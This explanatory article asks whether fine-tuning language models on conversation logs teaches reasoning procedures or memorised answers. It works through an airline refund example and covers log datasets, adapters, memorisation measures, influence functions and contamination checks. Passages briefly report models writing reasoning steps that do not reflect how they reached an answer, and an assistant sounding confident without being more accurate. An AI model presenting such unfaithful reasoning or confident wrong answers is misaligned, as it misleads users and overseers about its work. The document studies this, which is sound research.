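# Whether fine-tuning on production conversation logs teaches reasoning procedures or memorised answers

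## Conversation logs, fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies often fine-tune language models on production conversation logs to make them better at the work people bring to them. These logs record exchanges between real users and a deployed AI system, with any feedback the users gave. Often the training uses a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of parameters that is added to the model and trained while the original parameters stay fixed. If the replies improve, it is still unclear whether the model has learned how to work out answers or has stored answers from the logs.

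Suppose an airline fine-tunes its support assistant on a year of chats, some of them finished by human staff, and the assistant now handles refunds better. Suppose also that passengers who cancel a week ahead get their fare back minus a €60 fee. The assistant may have learned to subtract €60 from the fare. It may instead have learned that "€180" is usually a good reply, because the airline's most popular ticket costs €240. Or it may have picked up the staff's tone, apologising first and then naming a figure without hedging, which makes customers happier even though the figures are right no more often than before. It is also possible that the model could already subtract and the training only taught it when to do so. The airline cannot distinguish these possibilities using average customer ratings alone.

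### What a log holds

In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) represent one session of a log as a query, the system's reply, and any later turns. A company's own log can also hold thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tool calls, which are the requests a model sends to other software. For the airline, the tool calls may be the best part of the record, since they show which fare the assistant looked up before it named an amount.

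Conversation logs usually lack checked correct answers. Nobody reviews a year of chats to confirm each refund, and users provide little help. Wang and colleagues describe user feedback as sparse and unstructured, with people either leaving without responding or giving one coarse signal about the whole reply, such as copying it.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many AI failures users leave unreported. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT use. It marked 63% of the conversations as containing a failure, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of trouble. A second AI model agreed with the labels on the type of failure in 94% of cases, which is better evidence that the labels are consistent than that they are correct. Many of the conversations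 had only one user turn, which left the user no chance to complain. Among the longer ones, the invisible share was lower but still 50%. Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single-turn prompts to newer models and found far fewer failures. Most of these were again invisible, but that is to be expected when there is no second turn in which a user could complain.

Ratings do not fill the gap, because a thumbs-up only records that the customer was pleased. A customer who is confidently told that €200 is on its way will be pleased even if the answer is wrong, at least until the money arrives.

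Logs also tend to lack the reasoning behind a reply. A member of staff who typed "€180" left out the subtraction. AI systems often write out a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer, but public logs have mostly kept only the plain text. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It collects 142,808 conversations that people had shared by public link from five chatbot services, and it keeps the thinking traces where the service showed them, along with citations and code. Without such traces, a model trained on the log gets only the question and the result, and has to infer the steps between them.

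### The public logs

Companies that run large chatbots rarely release their logs, so researchers have collected their own by offering free chatbots in exchange for the transcripts. Two of these collections appear often in the literature.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024, with about two and a half exchanges per conversation. They came from two chatbots hosted on Hugging Face, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Users had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their chats. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of the opening requests were for creative writing or similar help, 7% were for coding and 6% were for mathematical reasoning. Most of the log therefore concerns tasks with no single correct answer, which makes it hard to use for testing whether a model has learned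 a procedure.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Nearly half of the conversations are with one open model, Vicuna-13B. The release has no user ratings. The researchers acknowledge that it contains a good deal of duplicate and low-quality material, and that most of the users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models.

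Neither log is a fair sample of ordinary use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users. The later part of the release also contained many prompts built on identical templates, apparently from people running bulk jobs such as translation through the free service. The paper's main analysis stops at September 2024 to avoid most of them.

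When a log contains near-copies of the same prompt, splitting it at random into training and test sets puts copies in both. A model can then do well on the test by remembering answers from its training data.

### Which chats the companies train on

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and users can switch it off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats are not used for training. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply. It may also use sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity. By default, OpenAI does not train on business accounts or API traffic.

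Since Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users on the Free, Pro and Max plans have chosen whether Anthropic may train its Claude models on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they do not. These terms do not apply to its commercial services. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the training data includes whole conversations but excludes incognito chats. It also excludes the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user pastes those contents into the conversation. Anthropic can train its safeguards on conversations it flags for safety review, regardless of the user's setting. Users could still choose whether to allow model training in July 2026, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

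The airline would most likely be a business customer, so by default its supplier would not train general models on its chats. The airline could still fine-tune its own model on them.

### The supervised loss

The plainest way to train on a log is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the model more likely to produce the recorded reply. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities, so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

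L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the recorded reply, and the sum runs over all the reply tokens. If "180" is one token in the reply "Your refund is €180" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

The loss is the same whether the model reached 0.9 by subtracting 60 from 240, memorising this chat, or learning how often "180" follows "Your refund is €". If the recorded amount was wrong, the loss pushes the model towards it just as strongly.

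Learning the rule lowers the loss on every correctly settled refund chat, including those with unusual fares, whereas memorising an amount lowers it only on chats where that amount is correct. But training often passes over the same log several times, and each pass is another chance to memorise individual replies. Zhao and colleagues, for example, made three passes over their log when they fine-tuned a model on it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

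The results of fine-tuning are also harder to interpret when another model wrote the replies in the log. A small model trained on WildChat is copying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is then hard to tell what the model learned from users' feedback and what it copied from a different system.

Preference training is one of two other kinds of training that use more than the recorded reply. It takes a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Wang and colleagues create these pairs from user complaints. A model turns the complaint into explicit rules and rewrites its first reply to follow them, and the rewritten reply counts as the better one.

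In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, receives a score for each, and is trained to produce more replies like those that scored well. For refunds, a program could score each reply by checking the amount against the booking, which would reward a correct figure regardless of what staff had typed in the logs. However, researchers disagree about whether training by reward generalises better than training by imitation.

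### The adapter

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. A low-rank adapter leaves a matrix W as it is and adds a correction to it, in the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by an AI company:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. Training changes only A and B. The adapter's rank, r, is usually far smaller than d or k, and α is a fixed scaling constant, which Thinking Machines set to 32. A maps an input of k numbers to r numbers, B maps those to d outputs, and the scaled result is added to W's output. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the first step of training.

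A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so there are 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% of the full matrix. A whole model contains many such matrices. Thinking Machines counts 3 million trained numbers for a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights.

A low-rank adapter is small, but it can still store answers instead of learning the rule. A few dozen common refund amounts take up very little space, and an adapter's capacity depends on its rank and on how many matrices it covers. The low rank restricts the shape of the change, since a rank-16 adapter can shift a matrix's output along at most 16 independent directions. This restriction does not determine whether the change encodes a method or a list of answers.

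Companies like adapters because they need less hardware. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, by Thinking Machines' estimate, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. One server can also keep many adapters in memory on top of a single base model, so a supplier could serve the airline and a bank from the same machine. For researchers, before-and-after comparisons are clean because W is frozen and removing the adapter restores the original model.

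### What depends on the answer

The airline needs a model that can handle new cases. Suppose the airline raises the fee to €75 and puts the new figure in the assistant's instructions. A model that learned to subtract the fee has a good chance of getting the new amounts right, while one that learned the answer "€180" does not. Wang and colleagues define success in training on logs as better average quality on new queries. That is the natural goal, but an average can hide the difference between these two models. If most of next year's questions repeat last year's, a model that remembers answers will score well until something changes, such as the fee.

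A higher test score after fine-tuning on conversation logs may also reflect memorised answers rather than better reasoning. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 45,000 conversations from their log of real chats. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose from 42.4 to 47.7. They warned that the log may contain questions from MMLU and from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability on which they also reported gains. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. They don't mention using an adapter. They also describe no test for memorisation, so the MMLU gain could come from better reasoning, familiarity with the question format, or recall. As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 conversations from the public release of WildChat for use in a separate benchmark.

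A model fine-tuned on conversation logs can also reproduce passages from users' conversations. Lowering the supervised loss makes the tokens of the logged replies more probable, and the model can reproduce a passage if each of its tokens becomes probable enough. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* fairly describes models as identifying general patterns rather than storing text like a database, but this does not rule out such reproduction. Opting out later does not undo the training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that earlier chats remain in models already trained and in training already under way.

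A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to settle such questions. OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether private material from his use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had contributed. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI said it had not accessed either man's data while pursuing the proof, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different. The company thought it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it could not rule that out.

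## What separates a procedure from a memorised answer

A model has memorised an answer if, without a particular training example and its near copies, it would give that answer only by luck. A procedure gives right answers across a stated range of cases, including cases absent from training. For the airline, the range might be every fare from €100 to €2,000 where the passenger cancels at least a week ahead. The airline should state the range before testing, because otherwise it could explain away any failure by shrinking the range afterwards.

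These definitions cover only a model's behaviour, and the mechanism behind it can be messy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain interval, and together they usually produce the right result. The researchers call this neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. By the behavioural definition, it is a procedure over whatever range of numbers it gets right, and an airline whose fares stay in that range has little reason to want a cleaner method.

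### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, gave a formula for how far a model's performance on a training example x depends on having trained on x:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model does on x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The score is the average performance on x when x was in the training set, minus the average performance when it was not.

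Suppose the airline trains 400 copies of its assistant, each on a random quarter of the log. Each chat is then in the training data of about 100 copies and missing from about 300. In one chat, a passenger with a €317 fare got €290 back because a staff member felt generous. If 90 of the 100 copies that trained on this chat reproduce "€290", and only 3 of the other 300 do, the score is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, and the answer is memorised. In another chat, a passenger with a €431 fare got the usual €371. If 96 of the 100 copies that trained on this chat answer correctly, and so do 282 of the other 300, the score is 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02, so training on that chat made little difference.

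Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of web text and used the share of next tokens a model predicted correctly as M. In a collection of news articles, a text in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two notices about stock options, nearly identical apart from the company and the figures, each scored about 0.036.

The low scores for the stock notices suited the researchers, who wanted to find rare details and ignore boilerplate, but in a support log such scores would be misleading. If the log has 5,000 chats about the €240 ticket, removing one leaves 4,999 with the same answer, "€180". Each chat therefore scores near zero, even if the model has only learned to say "€180". To detect this, the airline would have to remove all the €240 chats together. If accuracy on that ticket then falls from 95% to 20%, the model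 had memorised the answer from those chats, and if it stays at 93%, the model can get the answer another way. A low score can also mean that the model failed to learn the example at all, as happened with the hardest texts in the study.

*TRAP* (2026) explains that both groups of models train on the same kind of data, so the measure cancels out whatever they learn from the rest of it. The drawback is that the measure needs many models. A single pair can give an unbiased estimate if each example has an even chance of being included, but the estimate is noisy. Checking only whether a model can reproduce a text takes much less compute because it requires no retraining, according to *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025). But that check can't show whether the model worked out an answer such as €371 or memorised it.

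### Facts, manners and old abilities

The €60 fee is a fact. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) separates factual knowledge, meaning discrete facts about entities and events, from procedural knowledge of how to do something. A model cannot derive the airline's fee, however skilled it is. It has to find the fee in its training data or its instructions, so remembering it is not a flaw. A learned fact applies more widely than a memorised answer, because the fee is used to calculate every refund, while "€180" is right for only one fare.

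*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared factual recall with mathematical problem-solving in OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data. On multiple-choice questions about facts in that data, the largest model scored 80% to 83%. On questions about events after the model's release, it scored about 44%, where guessing would give 25%. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had removed any newer question that one of the models could answer in open form, but some gap remained without this filter. On school mathematics, a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 90% on problems from its training data and 88% on unseen problems from the same collection. The model could work out answers to new mathematics problems but not facts about recent events. The study covered neither user logs nor adapters.

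A learned manner or format, such as the apology and the confident tone, is harder to tell from a procedure because it also carries over to new cases. The airline can separate the two by scoring only the amount. Sometimes, though, an apparent skill at making decisions depends on how the questions are worded. In tests on company-policy decisions, *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) found that one answer format had a 12.4-point advantage at catching the cases that called for a tool. When the same kind of cases were worded differently, the advantage was 2.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

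With elicitation, the model follows a procedure it could already follow before fine-tuning. Testing the fine-tuned model on new cases can't show this, because an old ability works on them as well as a new one. The airline would also have to test the original model, for instance by stating the refund rule in its instructions. Researchers disagree about how much of fine-tuning is elicitation.

### Hard cases

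A model that works out 347 × 68 by long multiplication needs six single-digit products, such as 7 × 8 = 56, and it may have memorised all six. It can still reach 23,596 without having seen the full problem before. It follows a procedure for the long multiplication but gives a memorised answer to 7 × 8, so the label "procedure" or "memorised answer" has to apply to a particular question, not to every step the model takes to answer it. Removing the memorised parts could also harm the model's performance. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that weakening the parts of models' weights that mainly support recitation harmed arithmetic and fact recall most, while logical reasoning without numbers largely survived.

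Some solution templates work when the numbers change but fail when anything else does. An assistant that always subtracts €60 will handle any fare, but will get the refund wrong for a passenger who cancels the night before under different terms. It has a procedure with a narrow range. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in a well-known mathematics benchmark in two ways, once lightly and once so that the original method no longer worked. Every model tested did worse on the problems that needed a new method. Many of the errors came from applying a technique from the training data without checking that it still fitted. The paper calls this a new form of memorisation. By the definitions here, the technique is a procedure and the mistake is using it outside its range. Whichever term is used, a test that only changed the numbers would have missed the problem.

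A model can recite a refund rule word for word and still apply it correctly. Suppose staff pasted the same sentence about the €60 fee into hundreds of chats, and the assistant repeats it exactly before offering a €371 refund on a €431 fare that appears nowhere in the log. The model has memorised the sentence but worked out the amount. Software that looks for copied text would correctly flag the sentence, but that isn't evidence that the model copied the amount.

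In the opposite case, the model recalls the answer but writes a correct derivation to go with it. A model could have memorised the whole line "431 − 60 = 371", so writing it doesn't prove that the model subtracted. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that was given only a few keywords from a problem and still produced the full worked solution with the correct answer, which suggests recall. A model can also choose an answer first and then find steps that lead to it, as Claude does in a mathematics example in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*.

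*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested the link between steps and answers on synthetic school maths problems, where a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid reasoning trace. Other models, trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems, never wrote a valid trace but still solved 82% of problems of the familiar kind. The paper notes that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful work internally. Written steps are therefore weak evidence for or against a learned procedure. A perturbation test is a better check because it changes an input, such as a fare, and measures whether the answer changes accordingly.

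The last hard case is an unstated rule that a model infers from scattered examples. This is the airline's situation if staff typed only amounts. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could afterwards define f and compute its inverse. This counts as learning a procedure, since neither the definition nor the inverses were in the data.

A model that can describe a function it was trained on may still not have learned a new skill. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained low-rank adapters on tasks that hid a function behind a random six-letter name. For f(x) = 3x + 2, an adapter on a single early layer let the model describe the function, whereas adapters on every layer mostly failed. The single-layer adapter added nearly the same direction to the model's internal state whatever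 the text was. The researchers suggest that the original model already had the concept and that the adapter steers towards it. If so, the model learned which known function the name stands for, which is closer to learning a fact than to learning arithmetic. The tasks were synthetic and included no user logs.

### Where answers come from in pretraining

The best-known evidence that models reason from procedures comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which documents had shaped a model's answers. Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with influence functions:

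influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

f is the log-probability of the model's answer, θ is the weights, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x. The gradients ∇L and ∇f show how small changes in the weights would affect L and f. H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and the researchers could only approximate it. A score of 1 means the document raises the log-probability of the answer by about 1. To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided each score by the answer's information content, its negative log-probability in nats. A score of 1 on an answer of 10 nats therefore becomes 0.1.

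They ranked 5 million pretraining documents this way for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope between two points.

The researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7.4% and zero for the mathematical questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, while factual questions mostly had their own sets of documents. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger, the researchers found code or formulas for calculating a slope among the top 100 documents. Individual documents also had less influence per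 nat on the mathematical answers than on most of the factual ones.

The comparison would prove little if the sample contained no answers to the mathematical questions. In part of the sample, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500, but a complete answer for only one. They thought it unlikely that the models were drawing on rare documents missing from the sample to subtract and multiply small numbers. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the possibility for harder problems.

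The 2024 result concerns pretraining and simple mathematics. The two models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, but the study ignored that data. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to adapters or conversation logs, where a model may train several times on a small set of repetitive chats. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that a model can overfit to contaminated data that appears often enough.

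Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but later work has tested parts of it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, never explicitly verified that high-scoring documents have the property in question. They trained small models with and without all the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind for one grammatical pattern, compared with at most 35% for facts. Many of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

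That is a reason to be cautious about any single ranking. It does less to weaken the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found, because a method that often misses the source of a fact would understate how much factual questions depend on documents containing their answers, and they still looked far more dependent than mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues had also removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model, and its accuracy fell more than when documents were removed at random. Neither check covers the rankings for mathematical questions.

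Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used a related method on another open model, OLMo3-7B. They found that social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on different regions of the pretraining text, and that the contrast was sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. When they made the model forget the topics that mattered most to a benchmark, it did worse on that benchmark than after random forgetting within the topic. These findings are compatible with the 2024 result but don't test whether the influential documents contained the answers. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to supervised fine-tuning, the stage that Ruis and colleagues had left out. It found that mathematics examples improved coding and coding examples improved mathematics, especially when the mathematics problems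 were hard and the coding problems easy. Stored answers are unlikely to explain why a coding exercise helps with mathematics, but elicitation might explain it.

### Why a model can do both

If the label attaches to a question, as the times table suggests, "procedure or memorised answers" is a poor choice to offer about a whole model. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an answer is memorised or comes from a procedure depends on the question, so the same model can deserve both labels.
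2. One model can follow a rule on some questions and recall stored answers on others.
3. One model can work out the rule's answer and also hold a stored answer to the same question.
4. Training on a conversation log rewards both.

If these hold, a fine-tuned model may well have both learned a procedure and memorised answers, and the remaining question is how much it did of each.

A model can be said to have "learned subtraction" even if it recalls a few of the answers, because the phrase summarises how it does over a range of questions. This answers a possible objection to premise 1, that a company has to accept or reject a whole model and that people sensibly describe whole models this way. The bag of heuristics raises a different difficulty, since it may be neither a procedure nor a memorised answer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*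 (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, so the categories overlap even there.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give mathematical support for Premise 2 in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In English, for example, "jumped" follows a rule, while "went" has to be memorised. In their model of learning, a fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follows a hidden rule and the remaining fraction ε is random. They measure errors on new cases to test whether the network learned the rule, and separately measure errors on the random labels to test whether it memorised them. A network with enough spare capacity can do well on both.

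Learning a rule and memorising exceptions can still compete. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, may improve performance on new cases while making the network forget exceptions. The theory is also limited to simple networks with random inputs, which are very different from a chatbot. In experiments on images, deeper networks largely avoided the trade-off. This work refutes the idea that memorising must prevent a network from learning the rule, but it doesn't show that a small adapter has the capacity for both.

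The evidence for premise 3 comes from *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small language model to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. The model learned to answer new sums almost perfectly, and it also reproduced nearly all the wrong answers from training. When the researchers decoded its provisional answers to the sums with wrong training answers partway through its layers, about half were the true sum, which the model had never seen for those questions. By the final layer, almost all were the memorised wrong answer.

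In a second task, the model had to find a person through someone else, such as "the crush of the mentor of Adam", and some training answers were again wrong. When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became worse at recalling the memorised wrong answers. Plain recall shouldn't need the mentor's identity, so the memorisation had built on the model's reasoning.

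When a wrong sum depends on one training example, the output is memorised, and the customer sees only that output. The underlying computation still matters, because if the question changes slightly and recall fails, the model may give the true sum instead. The models were tiny, and the researchers expect the ability to add to collapse once enough of the training answers are wrong.

Counterfactual memorisation does not detect a stored answer when that answer is also correct, because recalling it and applying the procedure give the same result. A model that knows the refund rule answers €371 whether or not it was trained on the chat, so the score is near zero even if its weights store the chat word for word. The score measures whether the answer depends on that chat, which is what the airline needs to know about refunds. Anyone concerned about customers' privacy would also need to check for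 the stored text.

Premise 4 follows from the supervised loss, which falls when the model learns the €60 rule and falls further when it also learns the exceptions, such as the €290 goodwill payment. But training may stop before the model learns the exceptions. In the addition task, the model gave the true sums for nearly all the mislabelled questions by step 4,000 and began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Du and colleagues mention grokking, in which a network memorises first and finds the rule much later, so the order isn't fixed. The loss therefore favours learning both the rule and the exceptions, but how far a model does so depends on the log and the length of training.

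### How much of the gain survives

The airline can address the remaining question by measuring what share of the gain from fine-tuning persists on cases the log could not have supplied.

share = (gain on new cases) / (gain on cases like those in the log)

Suppose the assistant got 50% of refunds right before fine-tuning, on both old and new cases. After fine-tuning, it gets 90% right on fares that appear in the log and 70% right on fares the airline has never sold, with the new €75 fee in its instructions. Accuracy rose by 40 points on the old cases and 20 points on the new ones, so the ratio of the new gain to the old is 0.5. This ratio would be near zero for a model that had only memorised amounts and near one for a model that had learned to subtract whatever fee applies. If the original model was less accurate on the new cases, each gain needs its own baseline. The ratio means little if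 accuracy on the old cases barely improved.

A share near one would not show that fine-tuning taught the procedure, because an ability the model already had, and that fine-tuning only elicited, would also carry over to new cases. New cases can also be too similar to the logged ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a model that has trained on the test question from one that has trained on thousands of similar questions and can answer the next by doing little more than completing a pattern. A fare of €241 is absent from the log, but a model could get it right by guessing close to €180. The new fee is a better test because it makes the old answers wrong.

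## Tests that need the training logs

The airline can call a test case new only if it knows the case isn't in the log. Unlike outsiders, it has the log and can check. It can also choose which chats the model trains on and retrain it without some of them, which outsiders can't do either.

### Searching for copies

The simplest search is for exact copies. A program removes capitals and punctuation from the test question and from every logged message, then looks for a match. Two customers rarely type the same sentence, so the usual next step is to look for shared runs of n words, known as n-grams:

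overlap(q) = (n-grams of q that also occur in the log) / (all n-grams of q)

For example, the test question "I cancelled my €240 ticket nine days before departure. How much will I get back?" has 15 words, which make eight overlapping runs of eight words. If the closest chat in the log has the same question with "ten" in place of "nine", six of the eight runs include the changed word, so the overlap is 2/8, or 25%. If the closest chat instead keeps "nine" but changes the ticket price to €317, the overlap is 4/8, or 50%. The second chat scores as the closer copy, although only the first contains the right answer to the test question, €180. With runs of 13 words, both chats would score zero.

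A high overlap shows that part of the question was in the log, but someone still has to read the matching chats to see whether the answer was there too. Standard phrases cause false alarms, since thousands of chats may share a greeting or a paragraph of ticket conditions. The search also misses paraphrases, translations and screenshots, so a zero overlap rules out only long verbatim copies.

Comparing the model's accuracy on overlapping questions with its accuracy on the rest can overstate memorisation, because the questions that people ask most often may also be the easiest. If the gap is 20 points after fine-tuning but was already 15 points in the original model, the training can account for only about five. The test questions may also have been in the original model's pretraining data, which a search of the airline's log would not reveal.

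To find paraphrases, the airline can use an embedding search. An embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For each test question, a program fetches perhaps the 20 closest messages, and a person or another model checks whether any of them is the same question. A confirmed match proves that a paraphrase was in the log. Finding no match is weaker evidence that there was none, because the search can miss paraphrases. The airline could estimate how many it misses by having staff reword 200 logged questions and then searching for the originals. If the search finds 170 of them, it misses about 15% of paraphrases of that kind.

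Embeddings often handle numbers badly. Questions about a €240 ticket and a €317 ticket may have almost identical embeddings, so a search can return hundreds of chats with the wrong fare. It can also miss a customer who mentions the €240 ticket once in a long complaint about a ruined holiday, because the rest of the message affects the embedding more than the fare does. Embedding each sentence separately helps with the long complaint, but not with the numbers.

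### Test questions that users paste in

Public test questions get into conversation logs because people paste them into chats. A researcher may type in a benchmark question to compare chatbots, and a student may copy in an exam question that a benchmark also includes. If a chatbot's developer later trains a model on those chats, the training data will include some of the test questions.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviews published research that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It estimates that researchers exposed the models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in roughly the first year after release. A model can become contaminated this way even if its initial training data was clean. Some of the leaks were avoidable. The review also found unfair comparisons, such as papers that tested open models on a whole benchmark but closed models on only a sample.

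The figure counts samples that OpenAI could have trained on under its policies at the time. Nobody outside the company could check whether it did, or whether any score rose as a result. OpenAI has long since replaced the models involved, but benchmarks can still leak this way in 2026. By default, OpenAI may train on benchmark questions that a researcher pastes into a personal ChatGPT account, but it normally does not train on questions sent through the API.

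The supervised loss covers only the assistant's replies, so what a model can learn from a pasted test question depends on the rest of the chat. If the user pastes a multiple-choice question and the assistant answers "C", training makes "C" more likely, whether or not it is right. If the user then objects that the key has B, and the assistant replies "You're right, the answer is B", the model also trains on the correct answer. If a researcher pastes in the official solution and asks the assistant to mark someone's work against it, the assistant will probably repeat the solution step by step, and the model may then train on the working as well as the answer. A company that finds a test question in its logs should therefore read the whole conversation before deciding how far to trust the model's score on that question.

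### Splitting the log

The airline can search the log for copies of its test questions and discard the questions that appear there. It can also build a test from the log by keeping some chats out of training. How it chooses those chats can completely change the result.

Suppose an airline's log has 10,000 refund chats. Of these, 9,000 concern 40 popular fares, with 225 chats each, and the other 1,000 concern fares that appear only once. The airline picks 8,000 chats at random for training and tests on the other 2,000. On average, 1,800 of the test chats will concern popular fares and 200 will concern rare ones. An assistant that memorises the refund for every popular fare it trains on, and gets only 10% of other fares right, would answer all 1,800 popular cases and 20 of the rare ones correctly, for a score of 91%.

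The airline then splits the chats by family. All the chats about one fare form a family, and each family goes entirely into training or entirely into the test. The test set now has eight of the popular fares, which again make up 1,800 chats, and 200 of the rare ones. An assistant trained in the same way has memorised the refunds for the other 32 popular fares, which don't help here, and it scores 10%. An assistant that had learned to subtract the fee, but made a mistake in one chat out of 20, would score 95% on both tests.

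Even a small family of near-copies can spoil a random split. If 80% of chats go into training, the chance that at least one of a test chat's k near-copies is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2ᵏ, or 80% for one near-copy and 96% for two.

A good score on held-out fare families shows that the model can answer correctly without having seen a logged chat about the same fare. The airline still needs the original model's score to know whether the training contributed. A poor score shows that what the model learned doesn't carry over to those families, provided the task was possible. If the held-out fares have a different fee that appears in neither the training chats nor the instructions, every model will fail, including one that subtracts perfectly.

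The test depends heavily on how the airline groups chats into families. If it groups them by wording, an English chat and a Spanish chat about the €240 ticket may end up on opposite sides of the split, and the model can copy "€180" from one to the other. Automatic grouping can also make families too large. A program that joins any two sufficiently similar chats will join A to B and B to C, and may continue until most of the log is one family that can't be split. For refunds, grouping by fare is better than grouping by wording, because a model could copy the amount from another chat about the same fare.

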